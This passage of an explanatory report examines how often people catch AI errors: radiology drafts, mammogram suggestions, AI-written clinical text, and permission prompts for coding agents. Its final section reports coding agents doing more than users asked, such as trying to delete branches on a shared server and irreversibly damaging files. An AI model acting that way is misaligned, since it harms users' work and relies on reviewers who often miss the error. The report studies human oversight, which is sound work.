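The cause is less certain. According to Air Force Times, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had set the coordinates using old intelligence that did not show the school. The National reports that the building had once been part of a military base. Its experts thought an AI error was possible but could not confirm one, and one said that failing to update the intelligence would ultimately be a human error. An investigation by Al Jazeera (2026) concluded that the attack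 was probably deliberate. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth said the US never targets civilians, and Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had played a role. Newsweek, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

If old data was the cause, the error could have happened with or without AI. A reviewer who checked the target against the same database would have found that everything matched, however long they took. To catch the error, they would have needed newer information, such as a satellite image showing the school.

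### What to do when capacity runs out

An organisation with too few reviewers can slow the system down. In the example of five-minute reviews, one reviewer at 80% load could handle 230 outputs in 24 hours, so the system would have to produce 230 in that time instead of 1,000. Each output would still get a full review, but the work that depends on the other outputs would be delayed. That delay matters more for a system that flags suspected strokes than for one that drafts marketing emails.

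Adding reviewers avoids that delay but may cost more than the output is worth. With Cigna's nerve test, for example, paying the claims was cheaper than reviewing them properly. Where a wrong approval does little harm, an organisation may sensibly let the machine approve cases by itself and have reviewers check only the refusals.

When outputs arrive too fast to review them all, people can review a selection, as Medicare's pilot does. The pilot also lets doctors with an average approval rate of at least 80% skip the process for a year, according to Virtix Health's *WISeR Model*. How well selection works depends on how the outputs are chosen. A reviewer who checks 230 of 1,000 outputs at random and catches 75% of the errors among them stops only about 17% of all errors. They can stop more if the errors are concentrated in the outputs they check.

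Finally, the organisation can stop claiming that a person reviews every output. Cigna's refusal of the vitamin D test carried a medical director's signature, which implied that a doctor had considered the case. If Cigna had told the patient that software had compared two codes and no doctor had opened the file, he would have known that an appeal was his first chance of a real review.

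## How often do radiologists correct a wrong AI draft or suggestion?

In experiments with mammograms (breast X-rays), experienced readers who saw a wrong AI suggestion often gave a wrong answer too. In one 2026 study, the typical reader found 39% of the cancers that an AI tool had missed, after finding 71% of the same cancers without the tool. Radiologists make these errors even though they usually have far more time to check an AI output than the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on a claim, and the scan often contains the evidence they need.

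The main hospital studies of AI-drafted reports measured how fast radiologists worked, how much text they changed and how good the signed reports were, but not how many of the drafts' errors the radiologists corrected.

### From scan to signed report

Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, describe how drafting works at Northwestern Medicine, a group of 12 hospitals based in Chicago:

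1. A technician takes an X-ray. The images go to a server, along with the reason for the examination and an earlier X-ray for comparison.
2. An AI model writes a draft report, typically within 3 seconds.
3. The radiologist opens the X-ray in the usual reporting software and selects a template that contains the draft.
4. They examine the images, check the patient's history and edit the draft.
5. They sign the report, and other doctors use it to decide on treatment.
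6. If someone finds an error later, the radiologist adds a correction, called an addendum.

This is prior approval, and it resembles the way senior radiologists already check trainees' reports. Some hospitals have a second check. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a Chinese workflow in which radiologists paste the AI's draft into their own software and edit it, and a senior physician reviews the report before signing. At Changi General Hospital in Singapore, radiologists start from a list of findings instead of a draft, each with a probability and a heat map marking the relevant part of the image. They accept or reject each finding and can type in anything missing.

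A draft can be wrong in several ways. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, distinguish omission errors, which are missed findings, from commission errors, which are findings that the scan doesn't support. A draft can also describe a real finding incorrectly. Suppose a patient has a large pneumothorax on the right, which means that air has leaked into the space around the lung:

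| Error | Draft text | What the radiologist has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Missed finding | "No pneumothorax" | Search the image and notice the air |
| Invented finding | "Large right pneumothorax. Fluid around the left lung" | Look at the left lung and delete the second sentence |
| Wrong side | "Large left pneumothorax" | Compare the text with the side marker on the image |
| Wrong severity | "Small right pneumothorax" | Judge the size independently |

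Naming the wrong side is a one-word error, but it could lead a doctor to put a drainage tube into the healthy side of the chest.

Good drafting systems now make errors about as often as radiologists do. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists found sentence errors in 12.3% of reports by a system called MAIRA-X and 11.0% of reports by human radiologists, a difference that could be due to chance. In another chest X-ray study, which Huang, Zhu and Ni summarise, 18.5% of ratings of AI reports identified a missed finding, compared with 17.8% for radiologists' reports. A reviewer who disagrees with a draft therefore can't assume the draft is wrong.

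### Drafts in everyday practice

Between November 2023 and April 2024, Northwestern's radiologists used AI drafts for 11,980 X-rays. Huang and colleagues compared these with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they had the tool. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Radiologists without the tool did not speed up over the same period, so a general change at the hospitals probably doesn't explain the drop. But the study was not randomised, and radiologists may have chosen the draft more often for easier X-rays.

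The researchers also compared each draft with the signed report. They counted the words that the radiologist had replaced, added or deleted, and divided the total by the length of the draft. The median was 0.31 for chest X-rays and 0.63 for other X-rays. In a 50-word draft, that would be about 16 changes for a chest X-ray and 32 for a knee X-ray.

Radiologists clearly edited drafts before signing them, but the measure counts stylistic changes as well as corrected errors. Shortening "no fracture is seen" to "no fracture" counts as two changes, whereas replacing "left" with "right" counts as one. The amount of editing also depends on whether the draft matches the radiologist's preferred style.

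Other radiologists rated 800 signed reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts. Their ratings showed no significant difference in accuracy. Addenda were equally rare, with 16 before the tool arrived and 17 with it. These results are reassuring but could hide a modest decline in quality. With only 400 reports in each group, the reviewers could easily have failed to detect a rise in serious errors from, say, 5% to 7%, and addenda reveal only the errors that someone notices later.

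In another part of the study, software searched the drafts of 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothoraces that needed urgent attention. It flagged 24 of the 33 that radiologists had reported. The other nine don't show how often radiologists corrected the AI, because only some radiologists had access to the tool and many of those who reported these cases probably never saw a draft. The count also starts from the radiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any pneumothorax that both they and the AI missed.

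People also made errors that the AI could have caught. One patient with a large pneumothorax went home from the emergency department because a preliminary human reading missed it. The hospital called the patient back six hours later, after a senior radiologist looked at the X-ray.

At the Singapore hospital, eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays without AI and then again, at least four weeks later, with it (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*). With AI, they removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of the X-rays and added a missed finding in only 3.1%.

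This gap may exist because the tool rarely missed anything but raised many false alarms. Alternatively, the radiologists may have been good at rejecting false findings but poor at noticing missed ones. The researchers set out to measure speed and did not assess accuracy, so the figures fit both explanations.

### Better reports with an unknown catch rate

On 30 November 2026, the medical AI company Aidoc released results from a larger study of First Read, its drafting tool. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), specialists reviewed more than 20,000 reports on CT scans and chest X-rays without knowing which radiologists had used the tool. They found clinically significant discrepancies in 2.4% of CT reports with First Read and 4.4% without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

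These preliminary figures come from the company that makes the product, which is still investigational. According to Aidoc (2026), US regulators granted First Read "breakthrough" status for chest X-rays in June. That status speeds up their review but does not approve the device for sale.

If the results hold up, patients get better reports when radiologists start from a draft, but radiologists may still be missing many of the drafts' errors. Suppose that every error they leave in a draft becomes a discrepancy and that they add none of their own. If 4% of the CT drafts are wrong, radiologists have to catch 40% of those errors to bring the discrepancy rate down to 2.4%. If 12% are wrong, they have to catch 80% to reach the same rate in the signed reports.

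If a software update makes the AI's drafts worse, a hospital whose radiologists catch 80% of errors has some protection. At a catch rate of 40%, most of the additional errors would reach patients.

### Faster reading and unedited drafts

Researchers can control conditions more closely in reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a fixed set of old scans with no effect on patients. Health Imaging's *Generative AI increases efficiency, quality of radiology reports* describes a study by Eun Kyoung Hong and colleagues, published in March 2025. Five radiologists interpreted 758 chest X-rays, first without AI and then with AI-generated draft reports. Their average reading time fell from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds.

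The radiologists also found more abnormalities. Their detection rate rose from 84.3% to 90.8% for abnormal outlines of the mediastinum (the central part of the chest) and from 77.7% to 87.4% for abnormalities of the pleura (the lining around the lungs). One reader, who was sceptical of the drafts throughout, took longer with them than without. The others accepted them more readily.

The fixed order of the sessions is a weakness because some of the improvement may have come from practice. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of such studies, also reports that the study's corresponding author disclosed working for the developer of the AI model.

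Hong's group tested a different model in another study that year. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) reports that five radiologists used it on 756 chest X-rays. During the study, their average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they accepted without edits rose from 54.6% to 60.2%.

The radiologists may have left more drafts unedited because they learned that the model's unfamiliar phrasing was harmless, but they may also have become less careful. According to Stempniak's *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, the researchers said the change did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. To find out whether it did, someone would have to check how many of the additional unedited drafts were wrong.

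Radiologists accepted 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones, so they were still responding to what the scan showed. However, their edits may have left some of the drafts' errors in place.

### Errors planted in CT drafts

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by planting errors themselves. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) did this in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, a pilot study with 20 chest CT scans. They had GPT-4, a language model, write drafts based on the original human reports and insert one to three errors into half of them. A radiologist and two trainees edited the drafts. For comparison, they also wrote reports from the standard template, which describes a normal scan.

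The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with a draft. An experienced radiologist found an average of 0.38 clinically significant errors per signed report with the template and 0.27 with a draft, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The paper does not report how many of the planted errors the readers corrected, but its numbers allow a rough estimate. The readers signed 30 reports that had started as drafts. About 15 of those drafts would have contained planted errors, for a total of at least 15 errors and possibly as many as 45. The signed reports averaged 0.27 clinically significant errors each, or about eight in all. If all the planted errors were clinically significant, the readers must have caught roughly half of them or more. But some may have been trivial, and any of those left in the reports would not have been counted.

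Acosta and colleagues also compared the standard template separately with drafts that had planted errors and drafts that did not. They found no significant difference in error rates in either comparison, though they acknowledge that the groups were small. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a company that develops radiology AI.

The software also made some errors easier to catch than others because it highlighted any text that described an abnormality, real or not. It would highlight a sentence about an invented nodule, but would have nothing to highlight if the draft left out a real one.

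### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

Many AI tools offer a suggestion instead of a full draft. On a mammogram, for example, a tool may mark a suspicious area or propose a category on a standard scale for the likelihood of cancer. Suggestions are easier to study because researchers can record whether the radiologist's answer was right or wrong.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, discusses an influential 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. The researchers showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was right but 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

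The experiment compares correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done on their own. Some of the fall may reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones.

*Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues (*Radiology*, July 2026), tested ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme with and without a commercial AI tool. The readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The AI was wrong on 28 of the cases. It missed the cancer in 14 and marked a suspicious area where there was no cancer in the other 14.

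AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that, for cancers the AI missed, readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The typical reader would have found about ten of these 14 cancers alone but only five or six with the tool.

More surprisingly, in cases where the AI wrongly flagged cancer, readers correctly judged 39% to be free of cancer with the AI's suggestion, up from 21% without it.

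On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. The AI had wrongly marked three areas, but their low suspicion scores, from 10% to 35%, may have helped readers by persuading them that the areas were probably harmless.

Even so, the readers dismissed only 39% of the AI's false alarms, and they caught the same proportion of the cancers it missed. Without AI, most of the readers would have found those cancers, whereas the false alarms were on mammograms that already looked suspicious to them.

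Another 2026 study changed the AI's advice by smaller amounts. Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The team secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations up or down by one category, which kept them plausible. When the radiologists saw the AI's advice before deciding, they followed it in 36.1% of the altered cases.

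In other cases, they decided before seeing the AI's advice, then abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of the altered cases. Deciding first therefore gave them little protection in this experiment. When wrong advice came first, the most experienced pair followed it in 30.0% of cases and the least experienced pair in 41.7%, although groups of two are too small to draw firm conclusions from about experience.

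### Why missing findings are harder to correct

A radiologist can check a false finding by looking where the draft says it is. If a draft describes a nodule in the upper right lung, they can check that spot and delete the sentence if nothing is there. To catch a missing finding, they have to search the whole scan without knowing whether there is anything to find. *For the record*, a review of AI-generated clinical notes, similarly observes that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because a reviewer must recognise what is absent.

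When an AI lists no findings, radiologists may also search the image less and so miss the AI's error. In the NHS study, readers paused to look at fewer points when the AI had missed a cancer, making 0.44 of these pauses (fixations) per second instead of 0.47. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that "reduced search effort and fewer pauses" left lesions undetected. But the rate of pauses fell by only 6%, while the readers missed almost half the cancers they had found before. They probably looked at some of those cancers and dismissed them because the AI had not marked them.

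Reading times fit the idea that people search less when the AI finds nothing. In the Singapore study, radiologists saved most time on X-rays that the AI had classed as normal:

| AI's classification | Median time without AI | Median time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2 min | 12 s |
| Non-urgent | 2 min | 33 s |
| Urgent | 2 min | 55 s |
| Critical | 3 min | 1 min 56 s |

Some of this comes from not having to dictate a normal report. The radiologists had also seen the X-rays before, and by the second reading their first reports had presumably reached the patients' doctors. Still, they had only about 12 seconds to notice any missed abnormality.

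A larger study found a smaller effect in the same direction. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a prospective study of 18,680 chest X-rays, in which AI cut the average reading time from 14.8 to 13.3 seconds. Radiologists read faster only when the AI found nothing, and their time on those X-rays fell from 13.1 to 10.8 seconds. This is a sensible way to save time if the AI is nearly always right about normal X-rays, but it leaves less time to catch the errors that are hardest to spot.

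False alarms can be hard to reject, however. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on scans of blood vessels in the brain. On scans with false AI findings, inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of readings as unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable in both cases. To dismiss a false aneurysm, a reader has to know which normal variations in a blood vessel can look like one.

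### From the laboratory to the clinic

Disease is far more common in experiments like these than in normal work. In the NHS study, 40 of the 60 cases were cancers, whereas a large Swedish screening trial detected only 5 or 6 for every 1,000 women. Researchers use these "enriched" test sets because ten readers would otherwise have to study thousands of mammograms to see a handful of cancers. But readers who expect cancer in every second case may search more carefully and raise more false alarms than they would at work.

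The AI is also wrong much more often in experiments. *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists* (Iversen, 2026) describes a US study of 32,501 scans for blood clots in the lungs, in which an AI tool and the radiologists agreed on 97.8% of scans. Both may have given the same wrong answer on some of those, but the 2.2% on which they disagreed is still far below the 30% of cases that the Milan team altered.

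The harm from wrong advice depends partly on how often the AI is wrong. The Milan radiologists followed about 36% of wrong recommendations. At that rate, they would follow wrong advice in about 108 of every 1,000 cases if the AI were wrong 30% of the time, and in about 7 if it were wrong 2% of the time. The second figure could be too low, because people who rarely see the AI fail may trust it more and catch a smaller share of its errors. Pesapane's team therefore presents its result as a demonstration that wrong advice influences radiologists, rather than an estimate of how often this happens in screening.

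Researchers who plant errors in simulated AI output know the right answer, but those errors may be easier or harder to notice than a real system's. A real tool may tend to miss faint or unusual cancers, which people also find difficult. The NHS study avoided this problem by using a commercial tool, but it covered only one vendor's product, and its readers had little experience working with AI.

Correct AI suggestions also help radiologists, though studies of wrong ones can obscure this. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation* tested AI-generated diagnoses based on written findings from brain MRI scans. Radiologists changed their diagnosis in 128 of 500 cases after seeing the AI's answer. They replaced a wrong diagnosis with a right one in 104 of these cases and did the reverse in 24. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* describes a study of 150 mammograms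 in which 12 radiologists were more accurate with AI support and spent more time looking at areas with real lesions.

The evidence on whole reports is weak despite the many studies. Huang, Zhu and Ni reviewed 101 studies of AI report generation in medical imaging and rated none at low risk of bias, 72 at high risk and 14 at serious risk. They could not pool the results because the studies measured different things.

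To measure the catch rate in practice, a hospital would have to save each draft, establish independently what the scan showed, and check whether each error remained in the signed report. Northwestern already stores the drafts and signed reports, but establishing what a scan showed is harder. When its radiologists rated the accuracy of their colleagues' reports, they agreed unanimously on only 61.4% of them. Later scans or biopsies can settle some disagreements, but many patients never have either.

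## How often do doctors notice errors in text written by AI?

Few studies have counted the errors that doctors catch in AI-written text, and the results vary widely. Junior clinicians noticed 15.8% of the false statements in one experiment, while primary care doctors corrected about a third of the faulty replies to patients in another. In a children's emergency department, clinicians removed 82% of one kind of error and 27% of another.

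A doctor can check a text against a record, such as the patient's chart, or against medical knowledge. If the text wrongly says that a patient is allergic to penicillin, the chart may be enough to show the error. But the advice to "rest and drink plenty of fluids" may be consistent with the chart and still be dangerous for a child who needs to be in hospital.

### Replies to patients' messages

Many American patients write to their doctors through online portals, and more than 100 health systems use AI to help with the replies. A doctor must approve each reply before it goes out.

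Biro and colleagues tested how well this works in a simulation, published in 2025. They asked 20 practising primary care doctors from the Baltimore-Washington area to review 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four:

- a misspelt medication name
- outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
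- a reply about stomach viruses to a message describing a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed an average of two thirds of the four faulty AI drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five noticed the problem with the reply about ketoacidosis. Only one doctor corrected all four drafts.

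For each draft that contained an error, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent it without any edits. But at least 65% missed the error, so at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in.

Most of the doctors missed each error, although they could have caught the misspelling just by reading closely. The stomach-virus reply was harder to catch because it would have been reasonable advice for a different child. To see the problem, a doctor had to go back to the original message and recognise the signs of ketoacidosis.

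After the exercise, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use.

The messages were fictitious, so the doctors did not know the patients and could not harm them. Doctors may be more careful at work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in real pilots used few of the AI's drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed editing. Doctors probably made some of these edits just to shorten the drafts, which were generally longer than their own replies. The pilots mostly measured how much text doctors changed, not how many errors they removed.

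Newer drafts still need work. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers analyzed 146,000 patient portal conversations and compared doctors' real replies with drafts by Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and three smaller models. According to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026), the drafts often missed clinical context and could add to doctors' editing work. A draft that obviously lacks context wastes a doctor's time, but it may be safer than one that looks ready to send.

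### Medical information and diagnostic advice

In September 2026, the journal *npj Digital Medicine* published a study of how well junior clinicians spot hallucinations, statements an AI model generates with no basis in fact or in its source material. The clinicians used medical information from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, in simulated patient encounters. Ashoo (2026), in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, reports that they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations and that 13% of the clinicians detected none.

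These clinicians were also as likely to miss a dangerous hallucination as a harmless one. Even a low catch rate might prevent much of the harm if doctors concentrated on the statements that could do the most.

A trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026 gave doctors much better conditions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or about 12 minutes each, and could consult both GPT-4o's recommendations and conventional medical resources.

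The researchers randomly divided the physicians into two groups of 22. One group received GPT-4o's unmodified recommendations. The other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from then scored the participants' reasoning:

| | Unmodified advice | Errors in half the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
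| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The overall score also covered the evidence that physicians gave for and against each diagnosis and the next steps they proposed.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases came with correct advice. If that group did as well as the first on those cases, it must have chosen the right diagnosis in only about 62% of the cases with errors. The trial's statistically adjusted estimate of the gap between the groups was larger (18.3 percentage points), which would lower that 62% to about 54%.

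Neither figure measures how often doctors caught errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all, and the rest could neither follow an error nor catch one. The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may exist because correct advice helped physicians, as in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment.

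The trial shows that doctors with training in AI and access to medical resources can still be misled. Ashoo concludes that the training and resources made no difference to automation bias, but the trial can't show this because both groups had them. Perhaps the doctors would have done even worse without them.

Checking an AI's answer also takes more work than it may seem. Ashoo divides it into three steps: confirming that the cited sources exist and contain what the AI attributes to them, checking that the AI has interpreted them correctly, and judging whether the conclusion follows and suits the patient. The first step can take a minute, but the third may require the doctor to rebuild the whole argument, because an answer can cite every study accurately and still combine them into a bad recommendation. A doctor who does all this carefully may save little time by using AI.

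### Emergency discharge summaries

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on errors that an AI model made on its own in documents for real patients at a children's emergency department. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children to have their discharge documents either assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 of them, including 58 with AI drafts. Clinicians edited 48 of those 58 drafts before signing them.

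The clinicians caught some kinds of error much more often than others. The model had added 22 statements that the patient's record did not support, and the clinicians removed 18 of them (82%). It had also expanded 22 abbreviations incorrectly, and they caught only six (27%). In an invented example, a doctor's notes say "OM", meaning otitis media, an infection of the middle ear, and the model writes "osteomyelitis", an infection of the bone. A doctor who knows the patient may notice a whole sentence about something that never happened, but a wrong expansion is easier to miss because it is a real medical term where the doctor expects one.

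The errors that remained seem to have done little harm. Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, and families understood their instructions equally well in both groups. But with only 58 AI-assisted cases, the true rate of such discrepancies could be as high as about 5%. The trial took place at a single hospital, and nearly a quarter of the children were missing from the analysis.

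Errors can be very common in unreviewed AI summaries. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) tested GPT-4, an older model, on 100 adult emergency visits in San Francisco. Only 33% of the summaries were free of errors, 42% contained hallucinations, and 47% left out relevant information. Most of these errors were minor, with an average score of 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm.

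Hallucinations were most common in the care plan, while omissions clustered in the patient's history and physical examination findings. A reviewer with little time could use this pattern to decide where to look first, though another model might make errors in different sections.

Doctors' edits can also remove good material. In a South Korean study that JUCM describes, six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases, both with and without AI drafts. Evaluators rated the AI drafts 4.34 out of 5 for completeness before the physicians edited them and 4.23 afterward. The edited notes still scored higher than the notes written without AI (4.03). The physicians spent a median of 32 seconds on each AI-assisted note, less than half the time they needed without AI.

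### Notes drafted from recorded consultations

Some doctors now use software to record their consultations. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript, a language model condenses the transcript into a note, and the doctor reviews the note before it enters the patient's record.

Errors can arise at both stages. *For the record* describes a test in which one speech-recognition system changed an instruction to wear an orthodontic facemask for at least 16 hours a day into one to wear it for at least ten minutes. An orthodontist would probably notice that. Errors in short replies such as "mm-hm", which software often misrecognises or drops, are harder to notice. If a patient answers "mm-hm" to a question about chest pain and the software drops the reply, the note may leave out the chest pain and still read well.

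In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured the errors made at the second stage. They used a language model to write 450 notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations, trying 18 different combinations of prompts and methods. Two doctors compared every sentence of each note with the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript with the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements. The doctors classed an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

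They found hallucinations in 1.47% of the notes' sentences and omissions of 3.45% of the transcripts' sentences. These rates look tiny, but each note had about 29 sentences and each transcript about 110. Per note, the results come to:

| | All errors per note | Major errors per note |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Omitted sentences | 3.8 | 0.64 |

A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would therefore have about four major hallucinations and 13 major omissions to correct. Better prompts reduced these numbers, but one of the improved versions still produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions in 25 notes. Asgari and colleagues cite earlier research estimating that notes written by humans contain an average of at least one error and four omissions.

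Doctors miss omissions partly because the transcript is much longer than the note. A doctor can look for hallucinations by checking whether each of the note's 29 sentences is true, but to find omissions they have to remember the conversation or read the transcript's 110 sentences. By the end of a busy clinic, the doctor may not remember a morning appointment well. The recording may also be gone, since some products delete it automatically to protect patients' privacy.

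Checking a draft takes time, even without a full search. *For the record* reports that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft, which would add up to 90 minutes for 20 patients. But most studies of these tools in real clinics found that doctors spent less time writing notes, although few of the studies had a control group. Either writing notes without the tools took even longer, or doctors edit faster at work than in simulations, in which case they may also be checking less.

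Review can still be very effective. The same article cites research in which review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Many of these errors are probably easy to spot, because a misheard word often leaves a sentence that makes no sense. Language models' false sentences tend to make sense, so a similar reduction is less likely in notes they write.

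### Comparing the results

The four main studies measured different things:

| Text | Reviewers | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft replies to patients | 20 practising primary care doctors | Planted in 4 of 18 drafts | Caught about 33% |
| Medical information from GPT-4o | Junior clinicians | Hallucinations | Caught 15.8% |
| Diagnostic advice from GPT-4o | 44 physicians trained in AI | Planted in 3 of 6 cases, for half the physicians | 76% correct diagnoses, against 90% without planted errors |
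| Discharge documents from a model run by the hospital | Emergency clinicians | The model's own | Removed 82% of unsupported additions, caught 27% of wrong expansions |

The table doesn't show that the AI-trained physicians were the best reviewers. Their 76% is the share of diagnoses they got right, and half of their cases contained no error. They are also the only group in the three simulations known to have been allowed to look things up. Neither Medical Economics nor Ashoo mentions whether the other two groups could, or how much time they had.

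Experience may help doctors notice errors. The primary care doctors caught about twice as large a share of errors as the junior clinicians, but the two groups read different texts with different errors. None of the four studies reports how junior and senior doctors did on the same text. Experience partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions on mammograms, but it didn't make them reliable. Practising doctors missed two thirds of the faulty replies, so a hospital can't assume that senior doctors will catch the errors.

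In the discharge trial, the same clinicians were about three times as likely to catch an unsupported addition as a wrongly expanded abbreviation. A single catch rate for doctors checking AI text is therefore hard to interpret without a breakdown by type of error. If a new model stops inventing sentences but still misreads abbreviations, its drafts will improve, but clinicians will catch a smaller share of the errors that remain.

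This complicates any prediction about current models. GPT-4o is now more than two years old, and the best models of late 2026 are far more capable. Patients are exposed to the errors that remain after review:

errors left in the text = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose an older model makes a serious error in 20% of its drafts and doctors catch a third of these errors. About 13% of the drafts then go out with a serious error. If a newer model makes such errors in only 2% of drafts and doctors catch just 15.8% of them, about 1.7% of the drafts go out with one. Patients are much safer with the newer model, even though doctors catch a smaller share of its errors.

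A better model isn't necessarily better on every measure, however. Ashoo cites a 2026 study of medical assessments by an older OpenAI model, GPT-3.5, and two newer ones, o3-mini and GPT-5. Evidence supported the output of all three at similar rates, from 60% to 65%.

Wrong advice from a newer model can still mislead doctors. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* repeated the design of the *NEJM AI* trial with ChatGPT-5.1 and 72 physicians trained in AI, again with deliberate errors in three of six cases. Physicians who also saw cues about the advice's likely accuracy scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the advice alone, so the second group had missed something that the cues could help doctors find. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the trial can't show how often ChatGPT-5.1 makes such errors unprompted,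 or whether doctors would spot its real errors more easily.

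## How often do people stop a dangerous action by an AI agent?

In an experiment Anthropic published in August 2026, only 143 of 1,053 paid software testers (13.6%) refused a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The request appeared to come from an AI coding agent, a program that writes software and operates a computer on a developer's behalf. A command takes effect as soon as the developer approves it, and some of the damage is permanent, whereas a wrong sentence in a doctor's draft does no harm until someone acts on it.

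### How a permission prompt works

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that can read files, edit them and run commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) describes how a developer sets a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent then works in cycles. The model proposes an action, a program called a harness carries it out, and the model uses the result to choose its next action. One session can include hundreds of these cycles.

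Before some actions, the harness pauses and shows the developer a permission prompt with the command to approve or refuse. This is a form of prior approval, though many prompts also let the developer skip approval for similar commands in the future.

Suppose a developer has spent the morning editing a program and then asks an agent to find out why a test fails. The agent might request either of these commands:

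- `git status` lists the files that have changed and alters nothing.
- `git reset --hard` discards the edits made to existing files since the last saved version. The developer loses the morning's work, usually for good.

The two prompts look alike, and the developer can approve either with one keystroke. To tell them apart, the developer has to read the command, know what it does and remember that they haven't saved a version since breakfast. Sometimes even careful reading isn't enough. Zhong and colleagues give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

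Agents often cause damage by doing more than the user wanted. In one example from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project). The agent tries to delete the copies on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 in which agents damaged or leaked files, or were able to. In 40% of cases with a known outcome, users could not fully recover from the harm. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than a lost paragraph, so these reports don't show how common such accidents are or how bad a typical one is.

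### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment. Anthropic, which makes the widely used coding agent Claude Code, hired the testers through a research company for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

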